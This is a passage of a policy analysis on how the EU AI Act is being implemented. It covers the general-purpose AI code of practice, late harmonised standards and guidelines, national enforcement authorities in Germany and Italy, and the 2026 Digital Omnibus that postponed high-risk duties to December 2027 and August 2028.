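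Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, even though that chapter places the heaviest demands on developers of the most capable models. It has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. CCIA Europe also made the second objection, while the MEPs claimed the opposite, that the code narrowed the Act's scope. Both sides may be partly right, since a code can be strict about crawlers and paperwork but lenient about what a risk assessment must contain. In May 2026, Christoph still described Meta as the most prominent non-signatory.

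Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. The taskforce could spread good methods between companies, but it could also let them agree on a lenient interpretation of the code. Its value depends on how firmly the AI Office leads it.

The code's wording has stayed the same, as far as public documents show. The AI Office is to review the code at least every two years, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which would put the first review in 2027. In the meantime, the Commission has turned to interpreting the code. Its October 2026 report on Commitment 8 analyses the wording, context and purpose of the rules on internal responsibility and ends with a checklist for providers. The report focuses mainly on the measure on allocating responsibilities because the Commission sees the greatest need for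 clarification there. More than a year after the code's publication, companies evidently still needed help with the basic question of who is in charge of a risk.

### The code on AI-generated content

A second code covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content under Article 50 of the Act. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code* reports that six independent experts wrote it with input from more than 180 stakeholders. The Commission published it before the transparency duties applied on 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems are to mark their output in a form that computers can detect, and deployers are to label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. This code also became looser during drafting. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* finds that several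 measures mandatory in the December 2025 draft became optional, including information on where content came from and forensic tools for detecting it. There was a technical reason for the change to forensic tools, which the code describes as not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. The final version also allows a single marking technique in some cases where the draft required several layers, but it adds a common EU icon and a deadline of 2 February 2027 for making marking methods work together. As with the first code, following it helps to demonstrate compliance but does not prove it.

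### A short delay and a looser text

The late publication of the first code did little to reduce oversight compared with the enacted timetable, because the providers' duties still began on the planned day. The main loss was the companies' preparation time.

The changes to the content are harder to judge, because a draft is not binding. Even the looser final code was a gain over the law before August 2025, when developers of the most capable models had no such duties to the EU. But the final code dropped indicators from the second draft that the AI Office could have used to check the companies' performance. The office can ask for some of them back when it reviews the code, although the signatories could withdraw from a stricter version. That possibility strengthens the companies' position in any future negotiation, as it presumably did in the first.

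If the MEPs are right that the code is narrower than the Act, the consequences would be more serious. The Commission has promised that its oversight of signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. A duty that the Act imposes but the code barely covers could then remain fully in force and receive very little attention. No legislator would have voted to weaken it, and the only sign of the change would be that the AI Office did not ask signatories about it.

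## Late standards, guidance and national authorities

The code of practice for model providers came out 69 days late, but the duties it explained still began on time. The high-risk duties needed more preparation. Providers were waiting for harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC and for Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and each of the 27 member states had to set up authorities. This work ran late, and legislators cited the late standards and national preparations when they moved the application dates. It is less clear how far the delays kept companies from complying, and how much the EU's own institutions caused them.

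### Two requests and one finished standard

CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides by the committee's secretariat for national officials, describes what followed. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The AI Act's final text appeared only in July 2024, so the experts spent 14 months working out technical details for a law that was not yet final. In the second quarter of 2025, the Commission replaced the request and moved the deadline to August 2026.

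The task was large. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, lists a quality management system and a conformity assessment in addition to the technical requirements for high-risk systems.

The new deadline, August 2026, fell in the same month as the application date for Annex III systems. Even if JTC 21 had met it, providers would have had few or no usable standards on the application date, because the Commission would still have had to review each standard and cite it in the Official Journal before it had legal effect.

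In September 2025, the secretariat expected the first standards in the second half of 2026. A month later, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft could also skip its final vote if it passed the public enquiry, when national standards bodies gather comments and first vote. The boards had already suspended new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin on JTC 21 produced with the European Trade Union Confederation.

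The draft on quality management was the first to go to enquiry, and it failed the vote. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that when the enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, too few national members had voted in favour, and their countries' combined population was too small. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments, and JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle the disputed ones. CEN and CENELEC published the standard, EN 18286, in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date of its entry into force as a harmonised standard.

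CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect in saying that it "changes everything". EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which covers how a provider organises its governance, its documentation and its control over a system's life cycle. A software firm that follows the standard will work in an orderly way, but its customers may still be unable to tell when a score is wrong.

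The table shows how far the main standards had progressed. It draws on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list from July 2026, and on the catalogue entries in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) and *AI Risk Management* (2026), and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

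| Subject | Document | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026; harmonised standard from 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry from May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German edition of the draft out on 7 August 2026; comments until 7 October |
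| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development in July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

EN 18286 therefore appears to have been the only one of these standards in force in December 2026. The catalogue gives planned dates for two of the enquiries. The cybersecurity enquiry began eight months late and the logging enquiry more than 15 months late.

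### Why the drafts took so long

JTC 21 could not adopt the AI management standard that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had published in 2023, ISO/IEC 42001, because it was not written to meet the Act's requirements on health, safety and fundamental rights. In 2024, JTC 21 also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) attributes this to the specific European context. The risk management draft has to cover threats to people's rights as well as to their safety, which is unusual for a product standard. No test for discrimination in hiring software is as simple as loading a ladder until it breaks.

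The committee also works by consensus. Its members come from more than 20 countries and represent companies, researchers, consumers and NGOs. Nearly 200 people were entitled to take part in 2025. The secretariat told the Council that the subject had attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard. They needed time to learn the procedure, and each additional viewpoint took time to reconcile with the others.

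Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that a few large companies dominated the committee's work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. The Commission had told the group that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. The group argued that the public should know who writes harmonised standards because they are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice held in its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment. The complaint shows that the EU had handed sensitive decisions about fundamental rights to a private process that outsiders could barely follow, though it does not show that companies slowed the drafting.

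The emergency measures make this problem worse. If a draft passes its enquiry and skips the final vote, JTC 21 will address the comments in the next version, after the first is already in use. For example, a trade union might point out during the enquiry that a draft lets one person supervise too many systems at once, and the standard could still be published with that flaw.

The Commission's review of the drafts before public enquiry also took time. The working group finished the risk management draft in December 2025, and the enquiry began in May 2026. The draft on logging, transparency and human oversight went to the Commission in January, but the enquiry on its logging part started only on 28 May. JTC 21 split that draft into three in the meantime, so the review explains only part of the gap. The Commission argues that getting involved early reveals defects that would otherwise lead it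 to reject a finished standard. This is plausible, so some of the delay may have saved time later.

### The standard on human oversight

After the split, human oversight had its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN published the German edition on 7 August 2026, five days after Article 14 would have started to apply to Annex III systems under the original timetable.

According to DIN, the document contains terminology, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It applies across sectors, so the same text has to cover both CV-sorting software and surgical robots. The document will probably help the recruiter's software supplier more than her employer, whose duty to give her training and authority comes from Article 26.

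EN 18286 took about five months from the end of its enquiry to adoption and another three to become a harmonised standard. At that pace, providers could use the human oversight standard as a harmonised standard from around June 2027, some five months before Article 14 starts to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. It could be ready sooner, because work on EN 18286 had to recover from a failed vote. If the new draft also fails and the disputes over it are harder to settle, providers could again reach the application date without a standard.

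### Guidelines on what counts as high-risk

A company has to know whether its system is high-risk before it can use any of these standards. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on this question by 2 February 2026, six months before the duties were due to apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, 106 days late and only as a draft.

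The consultation on the draft guidelines was due to close on 23 June. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended it to 23 July and promised the final version by the end of the year. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), an article by lawyers dated 12 November, still referred to the guidelines as a draft.

According to Legal 500, the draft looks at how much a system actually influences a decision when determining whether it is high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants can therefore remain high-risk even if a manager signs every hiring decision. Otherwise, a company could use a token human overseer to escape the duty to provide real oversight.

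Even the final guidelines will settle only part of the uncertainty. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that they will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also cover only classification. Guidance on how to comply is to follow separately, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* by Bollard, King and colleagues (2026).

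### National authorities in Germany and Italy

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Naming an authority is easy, but it also needs legal powers, staff and a clear division of work with existing regulators. The laws in Germany and Italy arrange this in two different ways.

Legal 500 reported in November 2026 that Germany had "now established" its enforcement framework. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecommunications and energy, is the central authority for supervision, coordination and complaints. A job applicant who suspects that software rejected her unlawfully would presumably complain there. The financial regulator, BaFin, supervises AI systems used in regulated financial services, presumably including banks' credit-scoring systems. This arrangement uses BaFin's knowledge of banks, but the two authorities will have to agree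 on borderline cases and interpret the Act consistently.

Italy needed two implementing laws. The second appeared in its official journal on 8 October 2026, 14 months after the deadline for naming authorities and two months after the original application date for Annex III systems. Legal 500's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026) describes it as closing the last gap in the country's enforcement system. If the Annex III date had not been postponed, Italian employers would have had high-risk duties before the state had finished deciding how to enforce them.

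Italy's central enforcer is the National Cybersecurity Agency, which may inspect companies without notice. It already applies the EU's cybersecurity rules for essential services, so it receives incident reports and holds registers of many companies' suppliers. Its inspectors can compare what a company says about its AI with the company's earlier filings. The agency's background is less obviously suited to judging whether hiring software treats women fairly, and it will need other expertise to do so.

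Both countries now have about a year before the first high-risk duties apply, which is useful if their authorities use it to hire and train people. Until then, the Italian agency can use surprise inspections to enforce rules that already apply, such as the prohibitions, but not Article 14.

### What a provider could have done in August 2026

If the original date had held, the firm that sells the CV-sorting software would have had to comply without a harmonised standard in force. How far could it have got with only the text of the Act?

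Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into single obligations. They took 111 candidate statements from Articles 8 to 15 and removed those that only gave permission, addressed the Commission or added no duty of their own, which left 87 requirements. Four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted these into three groups: those about risks specific to AI, those that require a process and those that require documents. Most fell into the last two groups.

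Many of these need no further explanation. Article 13, for example, requires the instructions for use to include the provider's name and contact details. The software firm could also have switched on logging, written its technical documentation, appointed someone to manage risks and let recruiters overrule the ranking. It could have drawn on general standards that companies have used for years for its risk process.

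Other requirements are much harder to apply without a standard. Article 10 requires training data to be "sufficiently representative". The firm could compare its data with all job seekers in the EU, with everyone in the relevant profession or with the people who apply to a particular customer, and the result could depend on which group it chose. If the standard later required a method the firm had not used, the firm might have to collect new data and retrain its system. A large company can afford this more easily than a start-up with one product.

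The count by Schnitzer and colleagues is a poor measure of the amount of work, because one clause about data can take longer to satisfy than twenty about paperwork. All eight authors work for Siemens, and a court might classify some clauses differently than AI engineers would. Still, their analysis is good evidence that companies could have applied a large part of the law in August 2026.

The missing standards could have kept some new biometric systems off the market. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own conformity, but under Article 43 as enacted in 2024, providers of biometric systems may do so only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission writes. If neither exists, an outside assessor, called a notified body, has to assess the system. A provider in a country without a suitable notified body would have had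 to find one elsewhere in the EU, and if none had been ready, it could not lawfully have put a new system on the market. Products such as medical devices also depend on outside assessors, but the original timetable gave them until August 2027.

### Who was responsible for the lateness

Supporters of the postponement can reply that a rule doesn't protect people if nobody can apply it. If the duties had started in August 2026, some firms would have guessed at the requirements and others would have waited to see whether anyone checked. A rejected job applicant in a country with no working authority would have had a legal right but nowhere to complain. Firms that had tried to comply might then have had to redo the work when the standards arrived, which would have put them at a disadvantage to firms that had ignored the law.

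This argument is good when applied to biometric systems and to requirements that depend on a technical measure. It is weak for logs, instructions and override functions, which firms could have provided. It also depends on treating the state of the authorities as fixed, although governments decide how quickly to pass a law and how many inspectors to hire.

The opposing argument is that the institutions cited their own lateness as a reason to postpone the law. This criticism is fairest for the guidelines and the national authorities, because only the Commission could publish the guidelines and only the member states could set up their authorities.

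Responsibility for the late standards is more mixed. JTC 21 missed the first deadline and left most of its work unfinished at the second. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that CEN and CENELEC are responsible for planning the standards, and in its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission maintained that it had no power to interfere in their technical content. But the Commission issued the request for standards before the law was final, then chose a second deadline that left no time for its own review. It also had plenty of warning, since CEN and CENELEC had to report to it every six months, seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025.

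The Commission also had a fallback under Article 41, which allows it to adopt common specifications when the standards organisations miss a deadline and no standard is likely within a reasonable time. These would have been difficult to write for the same reasons as the standards, and the Commission might not have finished sooner. When the first deadline passed, it instead renewed its request to the same committee. In November 2025, it was urging JTC 21 to speed up work on what CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls the "long-overdue standards".

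Industry's role in the delay is harder to establish. Companies supplied many of the experts, and those that sell high-risk systems had a reason to work slowly because delay gave them more time to comply. There is no evidence that they slowed the work on purpose, and disagreement among national members is enough to explain the failed vote on EN 18286. The arrangement is risky even if everyone acted in good faith, because companies that would benefit from a later compliance date help write the standards whose completion affects that date.

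The readiness argument resembles the ferry example in which the transport ministry never opened its training college. The shortage was real, and the companies could not have fixed it alone, but the government was partly to blame. The argument also supports a narrower postponement than the one the legislators chose, limited to the requirements that needed a standard. The software firm would then have had to keep logs from August 2026, and a rejected applicant could have asked an authority to examine them once that authority opened.

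## How the postponement was proposed and adopted

The late standards gave the EU a reason to postpone the high-risk duties, but its campaign to lighten rules for business began before anyone knew how late the standards would be. In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the European Commission a report on Europe's competitiveness. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the later proposal to amend the Act, cites his report and one by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, for the view that accumulated rules had sometimes harmed competitiveness.

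In November 2024, EU leaders meeting in Budapest called for a "simplification revolution". In January 2025, the Commission set a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25 percent for all companies and 35 percent for small and medium-sized ones. From February 2025, it proposed a series of "omnibus" packages, each amending several existing laws at once. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council press release on the EU diplomatic service's website, lists ten packages, on subjects ranging from farming to defence. The amendment to the AI Act was part of the seventh.

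### Calls for a pause and the Commission's change of position

In June 2025, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in the AI Act. On 3 July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

The US administration pressed the EU on its digital rules in general. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Neither asked specifically for a later start to the high-risk duties.

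On 4 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly ruled out any pause or grace period. But in June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had said she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready.

On 16 September, the Commission invited evidence for a digital omnibus. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches work on its future ‘omnibus’ legislation* reported that it might reopen the AI Act for targeted amendments. The same day, Draghi said in a speech that the EU should pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks. By then, according to JD Supra's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), the Commission was reportedly preparing a pause in parts of the Act, though not a general moratorium. The Commission published its proposal, COM(2025) 836, on 19 November, four and a half months after its spokesman had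 ruled out a pause.

The lateness of the standards explains only part of this change. The Commission already knew in July that they would be late, because it had moved their deadline a few months earlier. Over the summer, the standards did slip further, and many member states missed the deadline for naming their authorities. Political demands also grew, and on 23 October the heads of state and government called on the Commission to "swiftly bring forward further ambitious simplification packages", including one on digital rules.

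### From proposal to law in eight months

The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available. It also set a latest date for each group of systems, in case that confirmation did not come. Parliament wanted fixed dates instead, so that companies could predict when the rules would apply, according to the European Union's announcement of Parliament's position. The final law fixes the start dates at the Commission's latest dates, in December 2027 and August 2028.

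The AI amendments were originally part of a wider digital package that also covered data protection and cybersecurity. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators separated them and fast-tracked them so that the new dates would take effect before 2 August 2026. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* (2026) noted that Parliament and the Council began negotiating on the day Parliament adopted its position. The last session was planned for 28 April, but the negotiators did not reach a deal until 7 May.

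| Date | Step | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission publishes its proposal | |
| 13 March 2026 | Council adopts its negotiating position | |
| 18 March 2026 | Parliament's two lead committees adopt their report | 101–9–8 |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position and negotiations begin | 569–45–23 |
| 28 April 2026 | Negotiators fail to agree | |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement | |
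| 13 May 2026 | Member states' ambassadors approve it | |
| 2 June 2026 | Parliament's committees approve it | 93–4–15 |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves it | 423–57–174 |
| 29 June 2026 | Council adopts the regulation | |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council sign it | |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes it in the Official Journal | |
| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force | |

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) gives the date of the Council's position. Agence Europe reported the committee votes in *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* and *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026), and the ambassadors' approval in *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026).

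The original AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's draft to signature, while the Omnibus took less than eight months. Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the Omnibus was also the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs adopted it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). They could do so because any group of ministers can formally adopt a text that the ambassadors have already settled.

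The EU published the new dates nine days before the old deadline. Until then, a firm selling CV-sorting software had to decide whether to spend money on meeting a deadline that would probably move. If it stopped work in November, it risked being unprepared if legislators didn't agree on the delay in time, but if it carried on, it may have spent the money earlier than it needed to.

### What MEPs were voting on

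Support in Parliament fell by 146 votes between March and June, and abstentions rose from 23 to 174. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), 135 of the 174 abstentions came from three groups on the right: the European Conservatives and Reformists, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations. All three thought the text simplified too little, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, so the fall in support does not necessarily show growing unease about the delay. The Patriots also moved to reject the agreement and lost by 468 votes to 135.

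Members of The Left cast 31 of the 57 votes against. The Left and the Greens saw no need to reopen the AI Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Yet 35 of the 46 Greens who took part voted in favour.

The Greens' vote may have had more to do with another part of the package, the ban on non-consensual intimate images, which Parliament had added after a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. Both the Greens and The Left welcomed the ban. MEPs who wanted the ban but not the delay had to accept or reject the whole agreement, so the 423 votes in favour are a poor measure of support for the delay. Parliament could have voted on the two as separate laws, but that would have taken longer and might have given the ban a smaller majority.

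National politics also affected the vote. Only 7 French MEPs voted for the agreement, while 9 voted against and 57 abstained. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes growing divisions despite the comfortable majority. It reports that even the French members of Renew Europe mostly abstained, although most of that liberal group voted in favour.

### A staff document instead of an impact assessment

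Under its Better Regulation rules, the Commission normally assesses the effects of an important proposal, compares the alternatives and consults the public before it publishes the text. It did not carry out a full impact assessment for the Omnibus. The Jacques Delors Centre argues that, in the digital package as a whole, the Commission presented substantive changes as technical and did not properly assess their potential impact.

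In a staff document published with the proposal, the Commission defended the amendments as technical adjustments that would give businesses, public administrations and citizens immediate relief without changing the laws' objectives or the standard of protection for fundamental rights. The document also analyses the problems with the AI Act, the proposed measures and their estimated impacts.

But the analysis covers savings for companies in much more detail than possible harm to the rights of people such as job applicants. The chapter on the AI Act is about 15 pages long, and its section on preserving the Act's objectives and on other impacts takes up about two. The document has annexes on competitiveness, small firms and cost savings, but none on fundamental rights.

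The change of date also seems more than technical, because it determines whether a recruiter's software has to allow human oversight in 2026 or at the end of 2027. A full assessment could have compared postponing every high-risk duty with postponing only those that needed a standard, and estimated how many more systems the later date would exempt.

The Commission's best defence for not doing a full assessment is that it would have taken months, and the duties were due to start in August 2026. This is a good argument if the available time is counted from November 2025, but a weaker one if it is counted from spring 2025, when the first deadline for the standards passed and the Commission could have begun an assessment.

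### Four weeks for evidence

The call for evidence was open for four weeks, from 16 September to 14 October 2025, and the Commission published its proposal 36 days after it closed. Respondents could comment on the EU's digital rules in general, but not on the new dates, which the Commission had not yet proposed.

EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights organisations, complained that the Commission had promised in its call for evidence that there would be no negative impact on fundamental rights, even though it was considering whether to reopen laws that seriously affect those rights. Such an assurance is supposed to result from an assessment, but the Commission gave it before reading the evidence it was asking for.

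The Commission can reply that the four weeks were only one part of its consultation. In slides on the package, the Council of the EU lists three public consultations (on AI, cybersecurity and data), a panel of small firms, "implementation dialogues" and "reality checks", which are meetings about how rules work in practice. The staff document's annex on consultations is more than 40 pages long.

The questions the Commission asked are more open to criticism. Its earlier consultation on AI was about the Apply AI Strategy, a plan to support a competitive European AI industry while applying the Act effectively. Respondents that spring may have mentioned the Act's deadlines, but they had no reason to expect that their answers would support a proposal to postpone them.

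The Commission's own account of the answers also fits poorly with its case. The Commission acknowledges that stakeholders repeatedly said simplification was often more about explaining how to apply the rules than about changing them. EDRi similarly asked for better guidance. The Commission promised a long list of guidelines, but then missed the legal deadline for the first on the list, which covers which systems count as high-risk.

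### The Ombudsman's finding and whether it applies

On 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the Commission had committed maladministration in preparing other urgent proposals. Her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), which closed the inquiry on 23 June 2026, covers a proposal to reduce companies' sustainability duties (known as Omnibus I), proposals on migrant smuggling and a proposal on farm subsidies, but not the AI amendments.

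In all three cases, the Commission had skipped impact assessments and public consultations on grounds of urgency. Its rules allow this but do not define urgency, and the Commission had applied the term to situations ranging from farmers' protests to its leaders' new political priorities. The Ombudsman objected that, under such a broad interpretation, any situation could be urgent if the Commission's leadership decided it was. She also found that the Commission had kept poor records of who had approved the exceptions and why. For Omnibus I, the Commission's departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft.

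The Commission maintained that it had objective reasons for urgency in each case and needed discretion to act quickly. It has also argued that its Better Regulation rules are not legally binding. The European Ombudsman replies that institutions should apply their own rules. After the finding, the Commission promised to record and publish its reasons for future exceptions and to publish the supporting analysis within three months of a proposal. The Ombudsman welcomed this but found the promises too general. She added that three months may be too long, since legislators can pass an urgent law within a few months.

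Some of these criticisms apply more to the AI amendments than others. The Commission prepared the amendments under the same rules, with the same undefined notion of urgency, and again without a full impact assessment. The Ombudsman's doubts about calls for evidence also apply. She considers that they come too early, when people know little about the Commission's plans, and that people should be able to comment on its preferred options once it has worked them out. The complainants added that "reality checks" usually involve only companies.

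The Commission handled the AI proposal better in two other respects. It published the analysis on the same day as the text, so legislators had it from the start. It also had a more convincing reason for haste than political priorities, because 2 August 2026 was approaching. In April 2026, the Commission put legal deadlines on its list of factors for judging urgency, which is surely sensible. But it had known about this deadline since 2024 and could have acted earlier.

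The Ombudsman would have to examine the AI proposal separately before anyone could call its preparation maladministration. The Good Lobby's *The Food & Feed Omnibus proposal challenged before the EU Ombudsman* (2026) describes campaigners' complaint to her about another package, on food and animal feed, which the Commission also prepared with a four-week call for evidence. The call drew more than 6,440 comments, and the Commission published its proposals two months later.

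### What the data protection authorities advised

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gave formal advice on the proposal in a joint opinion. The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data. Digital Policy Alert's *EDPB and EDPS adopted Joint Opinion 1/2026 on Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the opinion to 20 January 2026, two months before Parliament settled its position.

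eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* reports that the EDPB and EDPS acknowledged the difficulties in applying the Act but warned that postponement could affect fundamental rights while AI was changing quickly. They did not ask legislators to reject the delay, but their press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) invited legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency, and to keep any delay as short as possible. They also wanted companies to remain responsible for teaching their staff about AI.

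The legislators took little of this advice on timing. They chose the latest start dates the Commission had proposed and postponed the main high-risk duties together. Most of the Article 50 transparency duties did start in August 2026, but the Commission had not proposed a general delay to them. The opinion was not binding, but it was the most authoritative call for a partial delay. It came from bodies with no commercial interest in the result, and early enough for Parliament and the Council to act on it.

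### Who influenced the decision

Who asked for what is well documented. The companies' letter was public, as were the conclusions in which national leaders demanded simplification. Opponents also objected publicly. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), a civil liberties group's response to the call for evidence, urged the Commission to reject outright any calls to "stop the clock". EDRi accused the Commission of letting corporations set the agenda.

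Lobbying records suggest that the two sides had unequal resources. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl calculated from the EU's public register that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions. But that sum covers lobbying on every digital law, and the companies report it themselves. It shows how much access and expertise the industry could afford, but not whether the spending influenced any particular provision of the Omnibus.

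The companies got only part of what their letter requested. They had asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for AI in products. They had also asked for a pause in the duties for general-purpose models, but those duties started on time. If large technology companies had dictated the result, model developers would probably have received relief too, along with the suppliers of hiring software and medical devices.

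It is still reasonable to think the companies had some influence. The Commission refused their request for a delay but proposed one within five months, even though it had already known about the main practical problem when it refused. It could also have changed its position because it became more worried about the standards over the summer, or because national leaders instructed it to. The effect of American pressure is even harder to isolate, because Washington complained about the EU's digital rules as a whole.

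Internal records of why officials changed their minds between July and November 2025 would be much better evidence than the sequence of events. Such records may be incomplete, as they were for the earlier packages. The Ombudsman found that the requests to skip the usual steps for those packages had come from the Commission's political level and its Deputy Secretary-General, and that the Commission had not properly documented its decisions to grant them.

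## The postponed duties for high-risk systems

The Omnibus postpones the high-risk duties by rewriting two articles of the AI Act. New dates in Article 113 delay the duties by 12 or 16 months. Article 111 governs systems already on the market when the duties start, and its new wording exempts more systems for as long as their design stays the same.

The table compares the original dates with those in the Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The old cut-off for existing systems comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, which shows both versions of the article.

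| Rule | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for Annex III systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
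| Cut-off for exempting existing Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Cut-off for exempting existing AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 24 months |

In a regulatory sandbox, companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. The later deadline for opening sandboxes helps governments but makes preparation harder for companies. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, the firm that sells the CV-sorting software will have four months to test there before its duties begin.

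The delay to the marking duty is much narrower. Image generators launched since 2 August 2026 have had to mark their output from the start, and only older ones have until December. The Commission proposed a six-month grace period for older generators, and the legislators cut it to four. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the other transparency duties, including the one for chatbots, kept their original date.

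### Which duties moved

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Section 1 determines which systems are high-risk. Section 2 contains the requirements for those systems, including logging, data quality and human oversight under Article 14. Section 3 contains the duties of the companies and authorities that make, sell or use these systems, including deployers' duties under Article 26 and the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27.

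Until December 2027, the Act therefore does not require the software firm to let recruiters override a ranking. It also does not require an employer to put a competent person in charge of the software, keep its logs for six months or tell applicants that the software was used in rejecting them.

Public authorities and lenders also have more time before they must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. According to Uuk, the Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026 and invited comments until 15 January 2027. Under the original timetable, deployers would have had to start assessments about three months before the draft came out. They could have written them without the template, though, because it follows a list of contents already in Article 27.

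The legislators exempted only Article 6(5) from the postponement. It requires the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk, and the Commission had already missed the deadline for doing so.

*EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, tells companies that the underlying obligations have not changed. This is true of Articles 14 and 26, but the Omnibus amends some of the other high-risk rules.

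### A start date tied to the standards

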